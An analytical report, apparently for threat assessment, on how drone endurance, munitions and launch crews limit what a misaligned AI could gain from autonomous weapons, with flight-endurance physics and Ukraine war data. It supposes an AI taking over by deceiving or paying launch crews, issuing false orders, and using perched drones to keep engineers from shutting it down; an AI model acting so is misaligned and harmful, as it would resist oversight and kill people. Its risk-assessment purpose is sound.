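# How far limited endurance, munitions and launch crews restrict what an AI could gain from autonomous weapons

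## What autonomous weapons are, and what leverage in an AI takeover means

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The US Department of Defense adopted a definition of this kind in 2012, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz recounts in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), and campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch have generally used something similar. The Department also defines human-supervised autonomous weapons, which select their own targets while a person watches and can override them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected. The boundaries between these categories are unclear. Horowitz points out that if a homing munition counts as "selecting" whatever it homes on, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World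 War.

These weapons come up in arguments about AI takeover, in which an AI gains control that people cannot reverse. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might turn armed machines against the people who could stop it. A weapon's leverage is how much controlling it would improve the AI's chance of a takeover. One objection is that autonomous weapons carry little leverage, because each soon runs out of fuel and munitions and needs people to launch and reload it. The strength of this objection depends on the weapon.

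### Kinds of platform

A platform is one unmanned machine, in the air, on land or at sea, that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. Many platforms now in use are of the second kind. A loitering munition can wait over an area before it dives on a target, and it normally destroys itself in the attack. The Israeli Harpy, which searches for a certain type of radar, is an old example. A one-way attack drone, such as Russia's Shahed and Geran drones, flies a long way to its target and explodes there. The jet-powered Geran-5 flies so much like a cruise missile that people often call it a "missile-drone", according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026). An FPV (first-person view) drone is small and cheap. Its pilot steers it through its camera, and it usually makes only one trip.

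Other platforms carry munitions and return after a mission. They include the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Chinese CH-4, which are drones that fire missiles, and the Protector, an unmanned patrol boat that Israel has operated.

Whether a drone can be reused directly affects the leverage it provides. A one-way drone can attack only once, so each further attack needs another drone and someone to launch it. A Reaper can be reused, but a ground crew must refuel and rearm it first. Both have limited endurance, which is the time a platform can operate before it must refuel or recharge. A fleet is a group of many platforms held by one force. It is a swarm only if the platforms coordinate with one another during a mission.

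### One attack, from target choice to impact

Most drones that the press calls "AI drones" have terminal autonomy, which means that software steers them through the last part of an attack without an operator, usually onto a target a person has chosen.

A person chooses the target vehicle, or at least the road on which to look for one. A launch crew prepares, arms and launches the drone. Software may help it navigate. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that her company's aircraft compare the camera's view with a map to make a final correction. Near the target, the operator picks out the vehicle on the video. Jamming often cuts the link at this point, and the terminal software takes over until the drone hits something and explodes. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that a computing system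 compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the match.

In this sequence the person makes every judgement about what to attack, and the software steers the last stretch. Once the link is gone, nobody can correct a bad match. Militaries distinguish between a human "in the loop", who takes part directly in the critical decision, and a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. Terekh says Fire Point uses both arrangements, but that a person still has to be in the loop for the final approach.

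### How things stand in late 2026

Most fielded systems still seem to work in this way, though the evidence is reporting and not a count of launches. Some of the best evidence is Russia's effort to keep a pilot connected. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a strike on a Kyiv business centre, using footage that Russian forces released on 29 September. A Geran-5 hit the building while a second jet-powered drone circled at nearly three kilometres, relaying the radio signal and filming the strike. Chains of such relays let an operator far beyond normal radio range watch live video and adjust the flight. Russia turned to them after SpaceX blocked its unauthorised Starlink terminals in February. It would have less reason to use them if it trusted its software to choose targets well.

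Some Russian drones and cruise missiles reportedly search for and choose objects by themselves. The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, attributes this claim to Ukrainian intelligence. The study states as fact that Russia uses drones and missiles that lock onto targets automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with the operator.

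The best-documented case of the latter is a strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 that killed three people near a petrol station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which follows a New York Times investigation, reports that these were the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from a Russian drone with autonomous AI targeting. Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage and found the object-recognition software unencrypted and still readable, Katola reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești*, which covers the same investigation, reports that Russian operators had set only the area or the general objective and that the drone then picked the exact object itself, most likely some propane tanks.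 It crashed into a wall before reaching them, and its remains killed the three people, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

Reports on the Kyiv strike of 2 December offer less evidence. Ukraine's Air Force counted 35 jet-powered drones that day, 29 of them aimed at Kyiv within five hours, UNN reported. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that the drones used an autonomous guidance system. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but does not say whether the drones over Kyiv were of those designs. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, came closer to saying so. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Beskrestnov*, he says that one electronic-warfare "dome" had blocked satellite navigation and another had blocked radio control, so the city was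 taking hits "at random" from drones on autonomous guidance. He wrote this on Facebook the same day, citing the day's events, which are much weaker evidence than a readable computer recovered from wreckage.

Two further details make his account more plausible. According to Скуратов (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, Beskrestnov told the Financial Times that under jamming the standard programme keeps a drone searching for its target as long as it has fuel, while another algorithm simply strikes anywhere. In OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says that some of Russia's AI-equipped drones are fully autonomous, that others mix remote and automatic control, and that their target recognition produces many false positives. Software therefore probably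 picked the final object for some of the drones on 2 December, often badly, within a city that people had chosen.

One expert told UNN that Ukraine's long-range drones also use AI to select targets. When the operator is too far away to react in time, the expert said, the drones use a stored database of vehicle images.

### Why a drone's software could not plan a takeover

Horowitz divides autonomous weapons into three categories, which show where a misaligned AI would and would not fit. The first is munitions, such as the Harpy, in which software helps a single weapon find its target after a person has decided to fire. The second is platforms, which are ships or aircraft that select targets and fire munitions at them. His nearest existing example was the close-in gun system that defends warships and bases, which has an automatic mode for when too many missiles arrive for a human operator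 to handle. (His "platform" is narrower than the sense defined above, which also covers a drone that is itself the munition.) The third is operational systems, in which software plans a campaign and directs other human or robotic forces to carry it out. Horowitz thought this category was the furthest from reality and the most directly tied to the existential risks that Stephen Hawking and others had raised.

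The drones over Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv are at the first level. Their software finds the part of the camera picture that looks most like its stored examples. Hetman says the system does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. Some of these systems run on a single-board computer that costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska. Russia fielded them while lagging in frontier models, the large general-purpose systems at the leading edge of AI. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) attributes this to Russia's heavy investment in narrow uses. A system can evidently be good at recognising a petrol station without being good at general reasoning. An AI that could plan a takeover would have to anticipate how institutions and individuals respond, hide its intentions, and revise a plan over weeks or months. A program that matches images does none of this, and making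 it more accurate would not bring it closer to doing so.

A misaligned AI would therefore run somewhere other than on the weapons and would have to reach them. One route is command software, which people or an AI use to assign missions to many platforms. In 2016 Horowitz knew of no autonomous weapon at the operational level, even in research and development, but the technology has since advanced. *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны*, a survey of military AI in the Russian magazine Эксперт, puts staff planning at the top of its scale and gives the American Maven Smart System as the example. Maven merges satellite, drone and radar data and marks possible targets on a map, and an operator then decides whether to strike. Ukraine's Delta system likewise combines drone video, satellite images and sensor data into one picture of the battlefield. Ніколенко (2026), in *«Розумні»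 дрони, автономні роботи та мільйони бойових кадрів*, cites Ukraine's deputy commander-in-chief, Andrii Lebedenko, as saying that the military is already integrating command-and-control systems and AI agents. Such systems are far more capable hosts for a misaligned AI than anything on a drone, but people still approve the strikes, at least officially.

An AI could also get weapons launched by deceiving, persuading or paying a launch crew, or by issuing orders that look legitimate. Horowitz anticipated a version of this without hostile intent, in which a planning system might make decisions that follow from its programming but that the humans carrying them out could not have predicted. The soldiers would launch in good faith. An AI that wrote or updated a drone's recognition software might also change what the drone attacks, but somebody would still have to launch it.

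### Three uses of force

Force could serve a takeover in at least three ways, and each asks something different of a fleet.

The AI might destroy its opponents by killing or disabling so many of the people able to resist that no organised response follows. Endurance hardly matters here, because this requires a great deal of destruction in a short time and the AI could use up every platform in the first hours. Success depends on how many platforms it can launch and on the hit rate, the share of launched weapons that strike their intended target.

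An AI might also coerce opponents over time by hurting them and threatening worse. Such threats work only while it can strike again, so coercion depends on resupply more than anything else an AI might attempt. Russia's campaign against Ukraine gives some idea of how much supply this takes. After daytime strikes on 2 December, Russia began an attack with 88 drones, including decoys, at six that evening. Ukrainian defences had shot down or neutralised 76 of them by morning, according to UA.News' *Russia attacked Ukraine with strike drones; air defense forces destroyed 76 targets* (2026), which also put the day's death toll in Kyiv at ten. The drones came from Orel, Bryansk, occupied Crimea and other launch areas, and Russia had a state's factories and crews to support the attack. By then, jet-powered drones had been over Kyiv almost constantly since late summer, and Ukraine was still governing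 and defending the city.

The remaining use is to stop people from shutting the AI down, for instance when they try to cut power to the computers it runs on. The AI would need to delay particular people at a particular place rather than defeat them, perhaps only until it had copied itself elsewhere or won over human allies. A small force might be enough if it is already in position and can stay there.

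### The argument as premises

The case for low leverage has no standard statement. Its parts come from different writers, most of whom were discussing something else, and they fit together as follows:

1. Each platform acts briefly and over a limited area.
2. Each platform destroys little.
3. People must launch each platform, and people must refuel, rearm or replace it.
4. A takeover needs force that is either decisive at once or renewable.

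If all four hold, an AI that controls the weapons but not the people who support them can carry out only a short period of limited violence.

Beskrestnov's remark about fuel directly supports the first premise, since even a drone that finds its own targets must stop searching when it runs out of fuel. Horowitz supports it for the loitering munitions of his time, which stayed up for hours, though he could already imagine successors that loiter for days and travel around the world. The second premise has no such direct support. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, warned in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that a malfunctioning weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. That implies a limit on what one weapon can destroy, but Scharre was stressing how much damage could be done within that limit, especially if many weapons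 failed at once.

Horowitz supports the third premise on launch. He writes that a person still fires the munition, and that a person has to activate and launch even an autonomous platform. But he is discussing moral responsibility, and says little about who carries the fuel. A military could keep a person responsible for every launch while automating most of the physical work, or it could do the reverse. The argument depends on people doing the physical work, which is a separate safeguard from having a person responsible for each launch.

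These three premises are about single platforms, but the fourth is about force as a whole. The fourth follows from them only if nobody can launch enough platforms at once for their small effects to add up to a decisive one, an assumption the list leaves out. Published estimates of mass harm are relevant to that assumption because they start from the number of platforms needed to cause it.

None of these writers defends the fourth premise, but it follows fairly naturally from the meaning of takeover. Lasting control must survive attempts to undo it, so either the AI's first attack leaves nobody able to try, or the AI must have force available each time somebody does. However, an AI might use force only to hold people off for a few days, until money, allies or copies of itself had secured its position. That force could be enough for a takeover without being decisive or renewable.

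## Measuring how long and how far one platform can act

The premise that each platform acts briefly and over a limited area is the easiest of the four to quantify. An assessor needs to estimate endurance, which is usable energy divided by power, and range, which is endurance multiplied by speed. A drone with 100 usable watt-hours that draws 200 watts flies for half an hour. At 60 km/h it covers 30 km, or reaches 15 km if it has to come back. Usable energy is less than the battery's labelled capacity, because operators keep a reserve and because a battery delivers somewhat less in total when the motors draw hard on it.

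### The power needed to hover

Multicopters are drones held up by several rotors, and they include most FPV drones. They stay in the air only by pushing air downwards the whole time, which is expensive. The least power that hovering can take is

$$P = \frac{(mg)^{1.5}}{\sqrt{2\rho A}}$$

where *m* is the drone's mass, *g* is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²), *ρ* is the density of air (about 1.225 kg/m³ at sea level) and *A* is the total area that the rotors sweep. The formula follows from the momentum of the air. The rotors must produce a thrust equal to the drone's weight, *mg*, and to do so they have to draw air through at a speed of √(*mg*/2*ρA*). Power is thrust times that speed. Large rotors that move a lot of air slowly therefore need less power than small ones that move a little air fast, a point that *Towards Long-endurance Flight* (2017) uses in sizing a petrol-engined quadcopter.

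Real drones need more power than the ideal because their propellers and motors waste some of it. In *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters*, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2021) put propeller efficiency between 50% and 70% and found that well-matched motors are about 75% efficient in typical use. With a 60% efficient propeller, about 45% of the battery's power does useful work, so rounding overall efficiency to 50% is slightly generous.

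A 2 kg quadcopter with 0.1 square metres of rotor area and 80 usable watt-hours can hover for about 14 minutes. It weighs 19.6 newtons, so the ideal power needed to hover is 19.6^1.5 / √(2 × 1.225 × 0.1), or about 176 watts, where 1.225 is the density of air in kilograms per cubic metre. At 50% efficiency the drone draws about 350 watts, which uses 80 watt-hours in 0.23 hours.

Flying forward changes flight time only slightly. In Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza's simulations, a multicopter needs about 9% less power flying slowly than hovering, because the oncoming air adds lift, and about 9% more than hovering at the speed that gives the greatest range. At that speed, the example drone would fly for 12 or 13 minutes. If the speed were 50 km/h, close to the best speeds they calculate for small commercial drones, it would cover about 10 km. A headwind of 25 km/h would cut that distance roughly in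 half.

Estimates of this kind are good enough for judging leverage. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza applied a pen-and-paper version of their method to six commercial drones, and every endurance estimate came within three minutes of the manufacturer's figure. Their range estimates were less reliable. They calculated 24 km for the DJI Mavic 2, but the manufacturer gives 18 km.

### Why payload competes with energy

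One of the six, the DJI Mavic 3, has a battery that holds about 74 watt-hours, slightly less than the drone in the example. Its maker says it flies for 46 minutes. It flies longer than the example drone mostly because it is lighter, at 0.9 kg, and partly because its rotors sweep a larger area.

Carrying a payload reduces a drone's range and flight time. Patnaik, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Scaling Laws for Energy-Optimal Horizontal Multirotor Flight*, derived how energy use grows with mass and checked the result in flights with two multicopters. If only the mass changes, the energy needed per metre at the most efficient speed rises in proportion to it. Adding 1 kg to the 2 kg quadcopter would therefore cut its range by a third, from about 10 km to 7 km. Hovering time would fall more, from 14 minutes to between 7 and 8, because the power needed to hover grows with mass to the power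 1.5.

A bigger battery extends a drone's flight time only up to a point, because the drone has to lift the battery too. *Flying batteries* (Jain and Mueller, 2019) shows that hovering time rises with battery size until the battery makes up two-thirds of the total mass, and then falls. Larger aircraft have the same problem. In an example from Seoul National University course material, an electric aircraft needs 794 kilowatts to hover. Hovering for half an hour would take nearly two tonnes of batteries, or 63% of the aircraft's weight, which leaves little for structure and payload.

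A drone has a maximum take-off weight, so a heavier payload often leaves less weight for the battery. The course material assumes that a battery pack stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram, so the example drone's 80 watt-hour battery weighs 400 grams. Replacing half of that battery with 200 grams of payload halves the flight time. An assessor should therefore be wary of assuming that a drone can fly for its longest advertised time with its heaviest advertised load.

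### What wings and fuel change

A wing gets its lift from forward motion, so the motor only has to overcome drag. A small aeroplane might produce ten times as much lift as drag. If it weighed 2 kg and flew at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), it would need about 29 watts of useful power, or 59 watts from the battery at the same 50% efficiency. The 80 watt-hours that kept the quadcopter up for 14 minutes would last this aeroplane about 80 minutes and take it more than 70 km. However, it could not hover or land in a space as small as a windowsill.

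Fuel makes a larger difference. Petrol holds roughly 12,000 watt-hours of heat per kilogram. Even if a small engine turns only a fifth of that into work, a kilogram of petrol does about twelve times as much work as a kilogram of battery at the density above. The aircraft also gets lighter as it burns the fuel. Long-range attack drones have both wings and fuel, which is why they can fly hundreds of kilometres while FPV drones fly tens at most. Multicopters can also gain from other energy sources, and *Nested Power Models for Multirotor Propulsion* (2026) mentions hybrid power and solar cells as ways to lengthen small drones' flights.

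### Current endurance and range

A weapon's published range can reflect the limit of its data link rather than its battery, as it does for the American Switchblade 600, an electric loitering munition. AeroVironment's *Switchblade600 Datasheet* (2024) says the first version flies for more than 40 minutes and loiters at 113 km/h, which is enough to cover at least 75 km. Yet it gives the range as only "40+ km", rising to "90+ km" with what the company calls forward pass. The product page, AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600*, attributes the extra distance to relays that extend the data link. Software that can finish an attack without a link would recover much of that distance, but it could not keep the munition flying once the battery was empty.

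The newer Block 2 flies for more than 50 minutes, and over 100 km with forward pass, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600 Block 2*. Army Recognition's *New Switchblade 600 Block 2 kamikaze drone* attributes an endurance gain of about 20% to larger wings and a bigger battery. The extra time is useful to a soldier, but the weapon still stays in the air for less than an hour.

Other loitering munitions last longer. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* reports that the Israeli Harpy has an endurance of 2.5 hours and a range of more than 300 miles, and that its successor, the Harop, can last up to six hours. The HARM, an American missile that also targets radars, detonates about four and a half minutes after launch.

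UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports Ukrainian military intelligence's figures for the K5-K, a variant of the Geran-5 one-way attack drone that has been in use since early autumn 2026. It has a range of about 1,000 km and cruises at more than 450 km/h, so it can fly for a little over two hours at most. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. Navy tests maritime surveillance drone* (2026) describes a large reusable surveillance drone that can fly for up to 30 hours at 12,000 metres. An armed aircraft of the same size would have to give up some fuel to carry weapons.

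Solar aircraft hold the endurance records. AALTO, the Airbus subsidiary that makes the Zephyr, reports in *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025) that one flew for 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes. An earlier Zephyr flight covered more than 30,000 nautical miles, according to the U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation*.

The best available endurance figure for FPV drones comes from an analyst, Felix Choussat (2026), who works on military technology at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. He says a drone carrying explosives usually lasts only 15 minutes, which is close to the result of the worked example. He also says drones on fibre-optic cable reach up to 40 km. A drone would have to average 160 km/h to fly that far in 15 minutes, so the two figures probably describe different drones.

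| Kind of platform | Example | Endurance | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | Typical armed drone | About 15 minutes | Up to 40 km for the longest fibre-optic types | Choussat, an analyst's estimate |
| Loitering munition | Switchblade 600 Block 2 | Over 50 minutes | Over 100 km with relays | AeroVironment, maker |
| Loitering munition | Harpy | 2.5 hours | Over 480 km | Brookings |
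| One-way attack drone | Geran-5 K5-K | About 2 hours, from range and speed | About 1,000 km | Ukrainian intelligence, in UNITED24 Media |
| Large reusable aircraft | Surveillance drone tested by the US Navy | Up to 30 hours | Not stated | The New Voice of Ukraine |
| Solar aircraft | Zephyr | 67 days | Over 55,000 km, on an earlier flight | AALTO, maker; U.S. Army |
| Sea drone | Magura V5 (Ukraine) | Up to 60 hours | About 800 km | Seller's figures, 2023 |
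| Underwater vehicle | Echo Voyager (United States) | Months | About 12,000 km | Boeing, maker |
| Ground vehicle | THeMIS (Estonia) | Up to 15 hours | Not stated | Milrem Robotics, maker |

The last three rows use older published figures and are best read as orders of magnitude. Even so, the Zephyr's record flight lasted more than 6,000 times as long as an FPV drone's flight. The small armed drones that dominate the fighting in Ukraine can each act only briefly, but that isn't true of unmanned platforms in general. Whether the longer-lasting platforms matter depends on what they can do while they are out.

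### Platforms that last for weeks or months

A solar aircraft collects energy by day and flies on batteries at night, so designers make it very light and slow. The Zephyr that covered 30,000 nautical miles took 64 days, averaging about 36 km/h. *Solar plane soars to 47,600 ft, on target to fly 100 hours* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes the ApusNeo, a solar aircraft that was attempting a 100-hour flight over the Canary Islands in November 2026. It weighs 47 kg and carries at most 3.4 kg, and short winter days also limit its flights. Such an aircraft can carry a camera or a radio for weeks, but almost no weapons.

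Skydweller, a solar-powered aircraft, is harder to square with the premise that limited endurance and munitions restrict what one platform can do. It has a wingspan larger than a Boeing 747's, weighs 2,500 kg and can carry up to 363 kg, according to Skydweller Aero, its maker, and *Autonomna solarna letjelica Skydweller izdržala osam dana u zraku* in the Croatian technology magazine Bug. By weight alone, it could carry several missiles, though Bug describes its intended missions as reconnaissance, electronic warfare and communications. Skydweller Aero's *AIAA’s Aerospace America Showcases Skydweller’s Historic Advances in Sustainable Aviation* (2025) says the aircraft is designed to stay up for 90 days.

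The Skydweller's best-known flight fell well short of its design endurance. Skydweller Aero (2026) reports that the prototype took off from Mississippi on 26 April 2026 for a US Navy exercise, patrolled until the exercise ended on 30 April, and came down in the sea on 4 May after eight days and 14 minutes. *Heroic Final Flight Of The Skydweller Drone Lasted Eight Days* (Werner, 2026) recounts that a storm on the way home had drained its batteries. Eight days is still far longer than any fuelled aircraft in the table can fly, but the flight is a good reason for an assessor to use demonstrated endurance in ordinary weather and treat the design figure as an aspiration.

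Balloons can last longer still because they need no power to stay up. Aerostar (2025) reports that one of its steerable stratospheric balloons flew for 336 days. Holding position is harder than staying aloft. Sceye (2026) kept a solar airship aloft for over 12 days between New Mexico and the coast of Brazil, but it held position over chosen areas for only 88 hours, less than a third of the flight. To watch one building for a month, an AI would need the endurance to hold position.

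These aircraft would mainly help an AI observe and communicate. This could give it some leverage, since a relay in the stratosphere could extend the radio links that limit weapons such as the first Switchblade 600, though the weapons' flights would still be short.

Sea platforms are a more serious exception. A boat uses no energy to stay afloat, and the power it needs to move rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a boat that halves its speed can travel about four times as far on the same fuel. A wind-powered boat can keep going for as long as its equipment lasts. In 2019 an unmanned sailing vehicle built by the American company Saildrone circled Antarctica in 196 days. It carried scientific instruments, but boats can carry far more weight than a solar aircraft without losing much endurance. Underwater vehicles share this advantage and are harder to find, but they are also hard to communicate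 with because radio hardly penetrates seawater.

Geography limits sea drones and ground vehicles even when energy does not. A sea drone can threaten ships, ports and perhaps installations near the shore, but it cannot reach an inland data centre or parliament, however long its endurance. Ground vehicles can reach such places and use no energy to stand still, but they move slowly over rough terrain, and a locked gate or a ditch may stop them.

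### Carriage by a larger craft

Choussat points out that a larger drone or a missile could carry small drones most of the distance. If a carrier releases the 2 kg quadcopter after 1,000 km, the quadcopter can reach a point 1,010 km from the original launch site, provided it does not have to return. It still has only 12 to 14 minutes of flight after release. Gliding extends the distance further, and Choussat says this technique already gets basic FPV drones more than 40 miles beyond the front line in Ukraine.

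Carriage therefore weakens the "over a limited area" part of the claim much more than the "briefly" part. An assessor who draws a 10 km circle around a drone depot will underestimate the threat if the same force owns suitable carriers. But a carrier is larger and easier to detect than the drones inside it, it needs fuel and preparation, and a defender who shoots it down early destroys everything on board.

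### Recharging without a crew

Stored energy limits a platform less if the platform can replenish it. Jain and Mueller tested this with a quadcopter that could hover for 12 minutes on its own battery. Smaller quadcopters, each carrying a spare battery, took turns landing on top of it and powering it through electrical contacts, and each flew off when its spare was empty. The main quadcopter stayed up for 57 minutes, more than twice the theoretical limit for that machine with any single battery.

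The experiment was a demonstration under favourable conditions, with a motion-capture system tracking the aircraft and people replacing the empty batteries by hand. Even so, several dockings failed to make electrical contact. Other researchers have built ground stations that recharge a drone or swap its battery. These are simpler, but the drone has to stop its task and return to the station.

If the 2 kg quadcopter needs an hour to recharge after each 14-minute flight, it spends less than a fifth of its time in the air. Keeping one airborne at all times then takes about six drones, before allowing for travel to and from the station. The station must also supply at least 350 watts continuously to keep that one drone in the air. The grid can easily provide this unless someone switches it off, so automatic recharging replaces a dependence on fuel with a dependence on a fixed place and its electricity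 supply. Whether the station also needs people is a question for the count of launch crews. Recharging doesn't help with one-use drones, which are destroyed when they explode.

### Waiting mode

The most important challenge to the premise that limited endurance restricts autonomous weapons is that a platform draws very little power while it waits parked, perched or moored with its sensors on. Choussat claims that small drones could perch under cover, check their sensors every few seconds and act "like improvised landmines for days or weeks". He predicts this from current technology and cites no drone that has done it.

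The claim is plausible, but only if the drone keeps its main computer off nearly all the time. If the example drone reserves half its battery for flying, it has 40 watt-hours left for waiting. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza mention an onboard computer that draws up to 10 watts, enough to use up that energy in four hours. To last a week, the drone would have to average about a quarter of a watt, and to last two weeks, half of that. Cold and damp would shorten the wait, and someone might find the drone first.

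One reply to Choussat's claim is that waiting adds no munitions. A thousand one-use drones can make at most a thousand attacks, even after waiting for two weeks. Waiting also leaves little energy for movement. The example drone can fly for about seven minutes, or some 5 km, on half its battery. If its target appears elsewhere in the city, or never appears, the wait was wasted. Waiting drones therefore cannot replace resupply when an AI needs to keep inflicting damage.

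The reply is right about the total amount of force, but it leaves two problems. One is that a threat can work without being carried out. A mined road stays closed for as long as people believe the mines are there, even if nobody steps on one. Brookings compares loitering munitions to airborne mines and gives limited flight time as the difference. Waiting mode removes much of that difference. A few perched drones might keep technicians out of a building for days without using any munitions.

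Waiting mode also changes when the launch crew is needed. Without it, the crew has to work within minutes or hours of the attack, when people may already have noticed that something is wrong. Waiting mode could let the crew finish days earlier, during what looked like an exercise or a routine deployment. The AI would still need people, but not their cooperation at the moment of the attack. This weakens the argument for low leverage more than any increase in flight time in the table.

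A drone that could recharge itself in sunlight could travel farther, but it would still have only the munition it arrived with. Choussat imagines future drones "sitting on your power lines and in the sun". A solar panel of 0.1 square metres might collect around 100 watt-hours on a bright summer day, enough in principle for one short flight a day. However, the panel's weight would shorten that flight, and a week of cloud would ground the drone.

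### Questions to ask about endurance

For a given weapon or fleet, an assessor should ask:

1. How much usable energy does the platform carry, and how much power does it draw when it moves, hovers and waits? A single endurance figure hides differences of a thousandfold between these states.
2. Does the published figure come from a design goal, a maker's test or operational use, and did the platform carry its full payload at the time?
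3. Is the range for a one-way trip, and in what wind?
4. Does energy run out first, or does the data link? If it is the link, a software update could extend the range overnight.
5. Where can the platform start from, once carriers and positions near the target are taken into account?
6. What could renew its energy without human help, how long would that take, and who could cut off the supply?
7. After its longest plausible wait, how far can it still travel, and how many attacks does it have left?
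8. How long would the AI need it to act? Fifteen minutes may be plenty for a single mass attack, while holding a site against engineers for three days requires waiting mode, a rota of platforms or a vehicle that can stand still.

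## Measuring how much one platform can destroy

Endurance limits when and where a platform can attack. The second premise, that each platform destroys little, is about what the attack achieves. An assessor can estimate this for one trip by multiplying four numbers:

expected targets destroyed = munitions carried × chance of working × hit rate × targets destroyed per hit

"Expected" means the average over many trips, so a hundred drones that average 0.33 trucks each would destroy about 33.

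The chance of working covers two failures that the hit rate leaves out: munitions that never leave the ground and warheads that strike the target without exploding. Published figures often mix the chance of working with the hit rate. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives enough detail to separate them. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025 and kept statistics on its flights. In 43% of flights the drone hit its intended target and exploded, and in roughly another 10% it hit but the warhead failed. About a quarter of all the drones had a fault that stopped them from taking off.

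The team's hit rate was therefore about 53%. Its chance of working was 75% for take-off times 81% for the warhead (43 of every 53 hits), or about 61%. With one munition and one target per hit, the estimate is 0.61 × 0.53, or 0.32. The team would therefore need about three drones from its store for each target. The estimate is slightly low because the crew could repair some of the faulty drones. An assessor who started from 43% and then deducted for duds would count the duds twice.

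Jajcay also gives a success rate of 20–30%, which includes missions that his team declined because of weather, faults or jamming. A commander can use that figure to estimate how often a request will succeed, but it is the wrong one for judging a stockpile, because a declined mission does not use up a drone.

The last number in the estimate, targets destroyed per hit, can be well below one. Most of the team's flights were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already struck, and fewer than one in ten flights delivered a precision strike that no other weapon could have made. A vehicle that has already been hit is probably easier to hit again, so the 53% may be too high for moving targets that haven't been hit before.

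### One-use weapons and reusable platforms

A one-use drone carries one munition, so it can never average more than the number of targets that one hit destroys. A reusable platform can carry several munitions and make several trips. Suppose a drone carries four missiles, each with a 90% chance of working and a 70% hit rate. It destroys about 2.5 targets per trip, or about 25 over ten trips, but someone has to reload it nine times. Without reloading, the total stays at about 2.5 even if the drone can fly for a month.

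Reusable drones already do much of the damage in Ukraine. According to Ukrinform's *Over 66,000 enemy targets in September*, Ukrainian drones struck 66,500 targets in September 2025, 39,200 of them with one-use drones. Drones that drop munitions and return presumably made most of the other 41% of strikes. They are also cheaper to use. Jajcay puts the cost of an FPV flight at about $500 and a dropped munition at under $100. An assessor who counts only airframes will therefore underestimate the damage a small reusable fleet can do with plenty of munitions and a willing crew, and overestimate the damage it can do without a crew.

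### A weapon that fires until its magazine is empty

Scharre's 2016 report, the most careful analysis of how much one autonomous weapon could destroy, is about accidents. It defines damage potential as the damage a malfunctioning weapon could do before a person could correct it. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, what it targets, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can go.

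Scharre compares four weapons that hunt radars and supposes that all four share a fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM needs a known or likely target and flies too briefly to have much chance of finding a wrong one. The Harpy searches a wide area for much longer and is more likely to make a mistake, but it can make only one because it destroys itself. The operator can decline to launch more, but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

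The other two weapons are reusable drones, which were hypothetical in 2016. One needs a person to approve each target, so the person can stop it after the first stray missile. The other needs no approval, so it could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Scharre imagines it staying in the air for 8 to 24 hours and roaming for thousands of miles.

He also warns that every copy of a weapon may have the same fault. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once, but identical software could fail in the same way across a whole fleet. He cites eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computer systems all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. He therefore argues that militaries should add up the damage that could be done by all the weapons of one type operating at the same time. A hostile AI might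 exploit such a shared fault to gain control of many weapons.

For judging an AI's leverage, Scharre's worst case is a sensible upper limit on how many attacks one platform can make. Under a hostile AI, nobody would be able to correct the weapon, so it would stop only when it ran out of ammunition or fuel. But the worst case is a poor guide to how much those attacks would matter, because an AI would choose its targets, whereas a faulty weapon wastes its munitions on whatever resembles a radar. Scharre also notes that a weapon that ignores commands could disrupt operations without firing, as drones in waiting mode might.

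### Hit rates from the war in Ukraine

Most hit rates from the war come from people with a stake in them. The four in the table come from Jajcay, a Ukrainian officer quoted by 112.ua, the Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025), and RUSI, a British defence think tank whose estimate Euromaidan Press (2025) reports.

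| Weapon | Hit rate | How the source arrived at it | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV drones, 2024–25 | 53%, or 43% counting only drones that exploded | Jajcay, from his team's flights | One team, much jamming, mostly targets already struck |
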